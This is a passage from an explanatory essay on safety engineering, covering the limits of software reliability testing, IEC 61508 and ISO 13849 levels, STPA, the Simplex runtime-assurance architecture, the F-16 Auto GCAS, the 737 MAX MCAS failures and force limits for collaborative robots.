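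However, the staged demands must resemble the real ones. A scanner that always detects an upright dummy may miss a worker lying under a shelf. The count also applies only to the version tested, so in principle testers must start counting again after every software update.

### The search for a shortcut

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined two ways to avoid such long tests. The first was to give engineers credit for repairing bugs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused failures had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They estimated that programmers would need to remove 23 bugs, and that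 finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down in this way because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

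The other possible shortcut was N-version programming. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier version of the paper, shows how easily it could mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Experiments can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

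Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low, whether a system uses one version of its software or several. Engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or stop trying to measure whether they have met it. Butler and Finelli found neither option "very appealing".

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). So 1,000 hours without failure justify only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. A developer's record helps little more. After n successes in n projects, similar reasoning puts the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will fall short. Mathematical proofs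 apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but not a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought it valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the results could be trusted only if the simulator was realistic and could detect wrong answers. They also denied having set a universal limit. How much engineers can establish depends on the system, and they can get much stronger evidence for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system than for an air traffic control network.

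### Integrity levels and performance levels

Engineers still had to decide how reliable a protective function should be. The standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers machinery controls, has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. The table gives the permitted range of dangerous failures for each level.

| Safety integrity level | Rare demand: chance of failing when needed | Frequent demand: dangerous failures per hour | Matching performance level |
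|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c (c is below 3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| None | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

In IEC 61508, demand is rare if the safety function has to act no more than once a year. For example, a reactor's emergency shutdown system might develop a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, and staff might test it once a year. A fault would then stay hidden for an average of about half a year, or 4,400 hours, before a test revealed it. The system would therefore be out of action about 0.44% of the time, which is also its chance of failing when the reactor needs it. This puts it in SIL 2, and more frequent tests would reduce its chance of failing.

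When demands are frequent, one will probably occur before anyone finds a fault, so the important figure is how often faults occur. The warehouse robot's planner calls on the scanner about 36 times a year, which counts as frequent. If every dangerous scanner fault leads to a collision, a limit of one collision in 1,000 years of round-the-clock work allows about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous faults an hour. This rate is just inside the strict end of the SIL 2 and PL d band. Another scanner in the same band could have dangerous faults almost nine times as often, causing a collision every 114 years. The designers should write the required rate into the requirement or choose the next level up.

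These rates make sense for hardware, which wears out. A software error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Since the testing needed to measure such failures is usually impractical, the IEC grades software by how people develop it. For each level, the standard recommends practices for specifying, coding, reviewing and testing, with stricter practices at higher levels. So "SIL 3 software" describes how carefully a team worked, and doesn't mean that anyone has measured fewer than one failure in 10 million hours.

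Aviation takes a similar approach, but more explicitly. Daniels and Tudor quote its software standard, DO-178C, which warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its practices proves about the finished system. Regulators have admitted to the same gap. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, as saying of the aircraft's software that "we are not able to establish to a fully verifiable level" what a regulator would like to know. The paper recommends designing systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately.

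### Correcting for common causes

Many protective functions have two channels, such as two scanners that can each stop the robot. If each channel fails in 1 of 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 1,000,000.

Engineers correct this figure by estimating what share of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. They call this share the beta factor. Suppose it is 5%:

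- Shared causes disable both channels in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands.
- Separate causes disable both in (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009 of demands.

The total is about 0.000051, or 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third scanner of the same kind would hardly help. Reducing the shared portion to 1% would cut joint failures to about 1 in 91,000. The designers might do this with a different sensing technology, a separate power supply, and a mounting point that the same forklift cannot hit.

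The beta factor is hard to determine. ISO 13849 gives designers a checklist of measures such as separation, diversity and protection from interference, and requires at least 65 points out of 100. The score is another grade for good practice and isn't based on a count of joint failures. Knight and Leveson's data give a rare measured value for software. An average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while an average program failed on about 700, so the shared portion was about 2%. Joint failures were still more than 30 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

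### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson concluded more radically from this history that engineers should stop treating accidents mainly as chains of failures and look for ways that a system's controllers, human or automatic, can give unsafe commands. Leveson and Thomas's handbook sets out her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in four steps. Engineers have since used it on software agents built on language models, and it works equally well on the warehouse robot.

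The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the robot, one loss is an injury, and the hazards include blocking an escape route and moving toward a person who is already closer than the stopping distance. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the robot must not block an escape route".

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. A shift supervisor tells the fleet software which aisles are closed to people, the fleet software assigns jobs to the planner, and the planner commands the motors. The scanner's controller can cut the drive. Position reports and records of emergency stops go back to the supervisor.

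In the third step, they ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here for the planner's command to drive.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The robot stays in front of a fire exit after the alarm sounds |
| The controller gives the command | The robot drives into an aisle where someone is kneeling at a shelf |
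| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot sets off before its arm has lowered a heavy box, and tips over |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot stops halfway across a forklift lane |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. In the kneeling worker's case, the supervisor closes the aisle to people at nine o'clock, and the fleet software records this. At ten the worker goes in to pick up a dropped box, and nobody updates the record. The planner therefore sends the robot around a corner at full speed. The shelf hides the worker from the scanner until the robot is 80 centimetres away, but the robot needs just over a metre to stop.

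Every part works in this scenario, so a fault tree built from failed components would probably omit it. The analysts can add a constraint that the robot must always approach a blind corner slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. They also look for reasons a correct command might have no effect, such as oil under the wheels.

Like a HAZOP, STPA uses fixed prompts, but its control diagram adds the supervisor, the fleet software and the beliefs each acts on. The results still depend on the analysts. If they leave the cleaning crew out of the diagram, they may never ask who tells the planner that the floor is wet.

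### The dispute over probabilities

STPA does not use failure probabilities, which Leveson considers an advantage. She argues that the figures for software errors and human decisions usually have no sound basis, as was the case with AECL's figures for the Therac-25. Analysts may also leave out whatever they cannot quantify, which makes the total risk look smaller than it is. And a failure rate does not cover accidents caused by software that works exactly as specified, as on the Mars Polar Lander.

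Accident records support her last point. Daniels and Tudor report that, as of 2022, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Several were lost where the requirements themselves were unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, which made it push the nose down after a sensor failed.

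Daniels and Tudor also reject the statistics of software testing. The zero-failure formula assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, but many programs carry information from one run to the next. In their example, a counter overflows on the 65,536th run, so a tester could watch 65,535 perfect runs and become very confident just before the program fails.

Statisticians reply that this test is badly designed. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out the conditions for a sound one. Testers must define what counts as a single trial, make each trial independent of earlier ones, usually by resetting the program's memory, and draw the inputs from the conditions of real use. A reactor shutdown device that resets after every command can meet these conditions, but the counter example cannot, so the formula does not apply to it.

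Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that many requirements are modest enough to test. The main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually demonstrated this by statistical testing. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 3,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the good safety record of airliners is itself statistical evidence, which became available only after decades of flying.

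The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither believes that a test before release can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that good development practice counts as evidence. Their strongest argument is that calling one development method safer than another means claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a statement about frequency. The same is true within a single project. If STPA produces forty unsafe control actions for the warehouse robot and the budget covers ten, someone has to judge which are likely, whether or not they write down a number.

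For this robot, the scanner's stopping function is a good candidate for statistical testing if it is simple, resets after each stop and rarely changes. The planner is a poor candidate because it keeps a record of where the robot has been, its inputs change with every delivery, and a new version may arrive before the testers have finished with the old one.

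## 1995 to 2021: a simple, proven controller takes over from a complex one

An agent can use a planner that nobody can test thoroughly if a simpler, trustworthy controller takes over in time to prevent harm. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. It belongs to a wider family of designs that engineers now call runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted fallback when needed.

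### The Simplex architecture

The original problem was how to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had improved a process and proved it on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

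Many plants ran three copies of a program and followed the majority output. Copies share their design errors, as on Ariane 501, and voting also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it even when the new version is better. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the plant follows the faulty output.

Sha and colleagues dropped the requirement that the programs agree. Two controllers can give quite different commands as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. A Simplex system has three parts:

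- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
- The simple controller does the job less well, but engineers can verify it.
- The switching logic lets the complex controller run only while the machine is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can still keep it safe.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, without adding, deleting or changing any, and then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program contains errors.

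A controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state the command would leave the machine in. If the command might take the machine out of the recoverable states, the switching logic rejects it. Otherwise, the logic accepts the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct.

The complex controller must also be unable to interfere with the simple one. In the 1995 design, all communication with the outside world can pass through the safety unit, so a faulty program cannot bypass it. The safety unit can also take priority on the processor, so a program stuck in a loop cannot stop it from running. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum, inviting the audience to add any bugs they liked to its control program. The audience's changes could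 improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, whose title became the approach's motto, recommends using well-understood classical methods for the simple controller. This controller should be designed to recover from as many states as possible, even if that reduces performance. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which the normal flight controls are new and complex, while the secondary controls use rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controls should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controls can handle.

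### When to switch

The switching logic checks the machine at intervals, and the complex controller is in charge between checks. The logic must therefore switch to the simple controller while recovery would still be possible after one more control period.

Suppose a faster version of the warehouse robot is 2 metres from an obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second, and the switching logic checks its speed and distance every 0.1 seconds. From speed v, the robot needs v²/4 metres to stop. Before the next check it will also travel v × 0.1 metres, so the highest speed at which the planner can stay in control is the solution of

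v × 0.1 + v²/4 = 2

which is about 2.6 metres a second. At 2.7 metres a second, the robot could stop in 1.8 metres if it braked immediately. If the logic waited for the next check, the robot would need 2.1 metres and would hit the obstacle. With a check only every half second, the limit would fall to 2 metres a second.

The equation assumes that the robot holds its speed until the next check, but the planner is untrusted, so designers should assume that it gives the worst possible command. If the motor can add 1 metre per second every second, the speed limit drops to about 2.5 metres per second.

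Engineers can rarely find the recoverable states of a pendulum or an aircraft with one line of algebra, so they often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. Similarly, a marble released below the rim of a bowl stays in the bowl because friction prevents it from rolling higher than where it started. If every state below some value of the function is safe, all of those states are recoverable. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a related kind of proof, the barrier certificate, for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden changes of mode. These methods usually find only some of the recoverable states, so the simple controller takes over earlier than necessary, which reduces performance.

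### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In the best-tested system of this kind, the complex controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixated on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Engineers tried warnings first. According to Air Force Magazine, they put six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and conscious pilots found the early warnings annoying and ignored them or switched them off.

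The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft itself. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how it works:

1. The system takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation equipment.
2. It scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead, divides the ground into bands by distance, and keeps the highest point in each band. This produces a simple profile of the ground.
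3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and a straight climb.
4. It compares this path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If the two come too close, it takes the controls, flies the pull-up, and then returns control to the pilot.

This is the Simplex rule in another form, since the system acts when further delay would make recovery impossible. The rule depends on time rather than on a fixed minimum altitude, which would be too high for level flight and too low for a steep, fast dive.

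The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, and it may act only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot, who may need to fly low, attack ground targets or keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last because pilots can disable Auto GCAS, as they could the six warning systems, and it prevents nothing when it is off. The ranking also suits a controller who is usually right. For a warehouse robot, an unneeded stop normally causes only a delay, so designers could reasonably rank preventing collisions above keeping out of the planner's way.

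To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew at the ground at many dive and bank angles. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to the last moment when the aircraft could still recover. Air Force Magazine reports that the designers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, which is too late for a human but enough for a computer. This eased the usual trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms, because the system could wait until after the point where pilots would pull up themselves and still save the aircraft.

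Crews tested the system by diving at mountains, after simulating every run. In the early flights over smooth terrain, they left at least four seconds to recover by hand if the system did nothing, then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. Staff in a control room watched each dive and could call an abort. One aim of the flights was to validate the simulation, which could be used to study closer approaches without risking a crew.

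The tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. If the staged dives resembled real ones, the formula for testing without a failure gives 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 emergencies. That is strong evidence by the standards of flight tests, but far from the one in a billion that regulators ask of airliners. The pull-ups also provide little evidence about false alarms, which testers had to look for separately in ordinary combat manoeuvres.

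Shapiro writes that the system worked by the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis of that data had counted accidents without dividing by flying hours. When he accounted for them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

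One of the first people it saved was a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

In the latest count, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, while the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These totals leave out at least one F-22, which Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* counts as a save in June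 2020. Some of the pilots were also pulling up by the end, so nobody can be certain that all of them would have died, but if even half would have, the system has done far more than six sets of warnings did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic function can also cause an accident. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger, further-forward engines changed how it handled at steep angles.

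MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. A false reading set off the same function on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

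Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback, assuming they would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a false angle reading would also set off, including a shaking control column and disagreeing speed displays. A congressional investigation later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic".

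The designers of Auto GCAS measured what pilots do near the ground and had the system check its own data. Boeing assumed how quickly pilots would react and let MCAS move the aircraft's tail repeatedly based on one unchecked sensor. The corrected MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the controls. These changes come close to the first F-16 requirement, to do no harm.

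### Ethical checks beside a planner

Roboticists have also tried putting a monitor beside a planner to enforce moral rules. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor sits between the planner and the weapons. It checks each proposal to fire against a list of rules drawn from the laws of war and the robot's orders. The shot must break no prohibition, and at least one order must require it. The governor then searches for the weapon and aiming point that would accomplish the mission with the least expected harm to civilians, and withholds permission if that harm is still out of proportion. In one of Arkin's simulations, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and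 the governor blocks the attack because the rules protect such sites.

A weapon's safe state is easy to define, because it can always hold its fire. Getting correct inputs is harder. Arkin's simulation supplied the fact that the site was a cemetery, but a real robot would have to work that out from its sensors. Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians. A governor that receives the wrong label will apply its rules correctly and still permit a shot it should have blocked.

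Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a different design on real robots in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Their "consequence engine" was a simulator inside the robot's control system. About twice a second, it simulated around 30 possible next moves and scored the likely outcome of each for the robot and any people nearby. If every move left the people equally safe, the robot carried on with its task. Otherwise it chose the move that was safest for the people, even at some risk to itself.

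The test used small wheeled robots, some of which played the people, and a virtual hole in the floor. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot being tested drove into its path and diverted it every time. When two did, the robot often hesitated. It set off toward one, ran its simulations again, found that the other now scored slightly worse, and turned around. In 14 of 33 runs it reached neither in time.

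The robot had nothing to make it stick to a choice, so small changes in the scores could make it switch twice a second. A simple rule to finish any rescue it had begun would probably help. The warehouse robot has an easier problem when two people step in front of it, because braking is the right response for both. Rescuing someone requires an active choice, and the consequence engine had no fallback that was good enough in every case.

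### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM turned the Simplex idea into guidance for aircraft makers in 2017 with its standard F3269, and revised it in 2021. The standard deals with what it calls complex functions, such as machine-learning autopilots and off-the-shelf components, for which a manufacturer cannot produce the evidence that regulators normally require. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) surrounds the complex function with four trusted components:

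| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for consistency before the other components use it |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides when to switch |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source only |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state or returns it to one |

A person can serve as either the complex function or the recovery function. In Auto GCAS, one of the standard's examples, the pilot is the complex function. In another example, a learning autopilot, the pilot is the second fallback, after an automatic one.

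Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted components must meet the integrity level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an unreliable autopilot could crash the aircraft, its monitor and fallback must meet the strictest level, and the autopilot itself then doesn't have to meet any.

Designers must also show that, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For the warehouse robot, this check would reveal the reversing problem that the HAZOP found, and the designers would have to fit a rear scanner or stop the robot from backing out of aisles.

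The monitor uses two boundaries. The outer one is the limit that the aircraft must never cross, and ASTM counts any violation as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. According to the 2017 edition, the distance between them should allow for the total time needed to process sensor data, reach a decision, start the fallback and complete it. In the robot calculation above, including the scanner's 0.2-second reaction time lowers the speed limit from 2.6 to 2.3 metres a second.

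A wide margin causes false alarms. Under the 2017 edition, manufacturers should minimise these because they undermine users' confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers must also prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. A robot that returns control to its planner as soon as its speed drops below the limit may accelerate and brake all the way down the aisle. The usual remedy is to require a wider margin for handing control back than for taking it away.

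The 2021 edition is also meant to let manufacturers update the complex function after certification without repeating most of the work. This is a large advantage for a planner that changes every few weeks, because the evidence for the fallback stays valid as long as the fallback and its operating conditions don't change. The evidence about risk carries over less easily, since a new planner may trigger the fallback more often. The 2017 edition suggests treating repeated use of the fallback in a single flight as a sign that the complex function is not working properly, so manufacturers need to keep counting how often the fallback is used after every update.

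### What the fallback depends on

This design depends on knowing the machine's state, which Sha and colleagues assumed from the start that the controllers could observe. If the warehouse robot's scanner reads 2 metres when the true distance is 1.8, a robot travelling at the speed limit will brake at the right time for that reading and still hit the obstacle at about 0.9 metres a second. Auto GCAS depends on its navigation data and stored map, so it cannot detect a mast that is missing from the map. An input manager can compare two sensors and detect when they disagree, which would have helped on the 737 MAX, but it cannot detect an error that both share.

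The designers' model of the machine also has to stay accurate. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, notes that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so the simple controller no longer works as designed. Oil on the warehouse floor has the same effect. If braking force drops to a third of normal, the robot's speed limit at 2 metres falls from 2.6 metres a second to about 1.6. Switching logic that still uses the old limit will leave the planner in control of a robot that needs more than five metres to stop.

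Finally, somebody has to know a safe manoeuvre. Pulling up is a good way for an F-16 to avoid the ground, but it can take the aircraft into the path of another. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore built a second system to avoid collisions in the air, with nine manoeuvres to choose from, and then had to combine the two systems so that neither caused the accident the other was meant to prevent. A heavily loaded transport aircraft may be unable to climb over a mountain and might have to turn away instead. Later designs extend Simplex to such cases or replace the switch with a filter that makes small corrections to each command, but both still depend on knowing what is safe.

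A simpler gap in the warehouse robot calculation is that it assumes the obstacle is fixed. If a person walks toward the robot while it brakes, the robot may hit them even though the switching logic classified its state as recoverable.

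## 2006 to 2026: robots that share space with people

A fence keeps people out of a moving robot's reach, but it also prevents them from working on the same parts as the robot. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write that robots without fences make automation affordable for small firms, which often produce many different goods in small batches. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, also expect a safety benefit, because fewer people would bypass a robot's protection when nothing blocks their way. Engineers who remove the fence have to replace it with a measurable limit, either on how close a moving robot may come to a person or on how hard it may touch one.

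### From fences to limits

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace its history. Part 1, for robot manufacturers, appeared in 2006. In 2011 ISO revised it and added Part 2, for the integrators who build a robot into a working installation. Neither part said much about people working beside a moving robot, so in 2016 ISO published a supplement, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on distance, speed, force and pressure. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this supplement and describes three ways of sharing space:

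- **Hand-guided control:** a person steers the arm directly by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but only gently.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Under the revised Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), integrators validate the whole application, which includes the tool, the load, the task program and the surrounding equipment. ISO compares two loads that the same arm could carry, a small, harmful one such as a hot metal bolt and a large, harmless one such as a box of paper tissues.

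Other changes reflect how much robot safety now depends on software. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required a few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20. Manufacturers must also assess cyber threats, because an intruder who raises a robot's speed limit over the network could endanger people working near it without a fence.

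### How far away the robot must stay

Section by section, the standard turns a general aim into something a tester can measure. For speed and separation monitoring, the measure is the gap between robot and person at which the robot must begin to stop. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks toward a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed ISO assumes. The arm moves toward the person at 1.0 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

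| Term | Meaning | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Ss | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 |
| C + Zd + Zr | How far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before detection, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 |
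| S | Total | 1.09 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, which the stopping-distance calculations for the warehouse robot left out. That robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds, and takes one second and 0.75 metres to brake. With the same allowances, it needs 1.92 + 0.30 + 0.75 + 0.20 = 3.17 metres, so its two-metre scanner range is more than a metre too short for someone walking toward it. To keep the two-metre range, the designers would have to limit the robot to about 0.9 metres a second. Alternatively, they could fit a longer-range scanner and have the robot slow down in stages as a person approaches, which would cause fewer full stops than a single wide boundary.

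The separation distance formula does not protect someone who runs. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person ran into it while it was standing still, and no separation distance would prevent that collision.

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes how to test whether a robot arm stops far enough from a person. Testers use an object to represent the person and measure the gap between it and the robot once the robot has fully stopped. They compare this gap with the minimum from the risk assessment, and report it for each test because it can vary with the obstacle, the arm and the sensors.

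### How hard the robot may touch someone

If a robot may touch people, its designers need to know how much force each part of the body can take. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the limits distinguish clamping, where the robot traps a body part against something, from free impact, where the body part can move away. They also distinguish force, which usually matters most for broad or padded surfaces, from pressure, which matters most for edges and corners.

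Zanella and colleagues set out the model that relates force limits to how fast the robot may move. A robot with effective mass m₁ moves at speed v and hits a body part with effective mass m₂, whose tissue acts as a spring with stiffness k. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. For the robot, it depends on the arm's position and load.

At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum gives that speed. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). The spring has stored this energy, and a spring pressed with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed for a force limit F:

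v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the limit for an impact on the chest is 280 newtons, roughly the weight of 29 kilograms. Suppose also that the effective mass is 10 kilograms for the warehouse robot's arm and 40 kilograms for the chest, and that the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ is then 8 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres a second. If a heavier box raises the arm's effective mass to 20 kilograms, the permitted speed drops to 0.48 metres a second.

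Hitting someone with a corner of the box can also lower the limit. If only one square centimetre of cardboard strikes the breastbone, a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre allows 240 newtons of force, so the arm with the lighter box can move at no more than 0.54 metres a second.

The model leaves out friction and damping, so testers also measure real contacts. Their measuring device has a force sensor behind a spring whose stiffness matches the body region. A rubber pad stands in for soft tissue, and a pressure-sensitive film covers the contact surface. The robot, carrying its real tool and load, runs into the device. Testers compare the peak force in the first half second with the impact limit, and they compare the force that remains afterwards with the clamping limit. The film shows whether an edge has concentrated the force in one spot.

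### Where the limits came from

Researchers found the limits by measuring how much force causes pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises a study that the University of Mainz completed in 2014 with 100 healthy adults. A machine pressed a small probe against 29 places on each volunteer's body with steadily increasing force until the volunteer felt pain. At the chewing muscle, the middle 80% of volunteers first felt pain at between 9 and 26 newtons. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises.

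Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, also tested impacts. Behrens and Pliske describe a pendulum weighing up to 20 kilograms that struck volunteers at up to 1.25 metres a second, a little harder each time, until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The doctors involved ruled out tests on the neck muscle.

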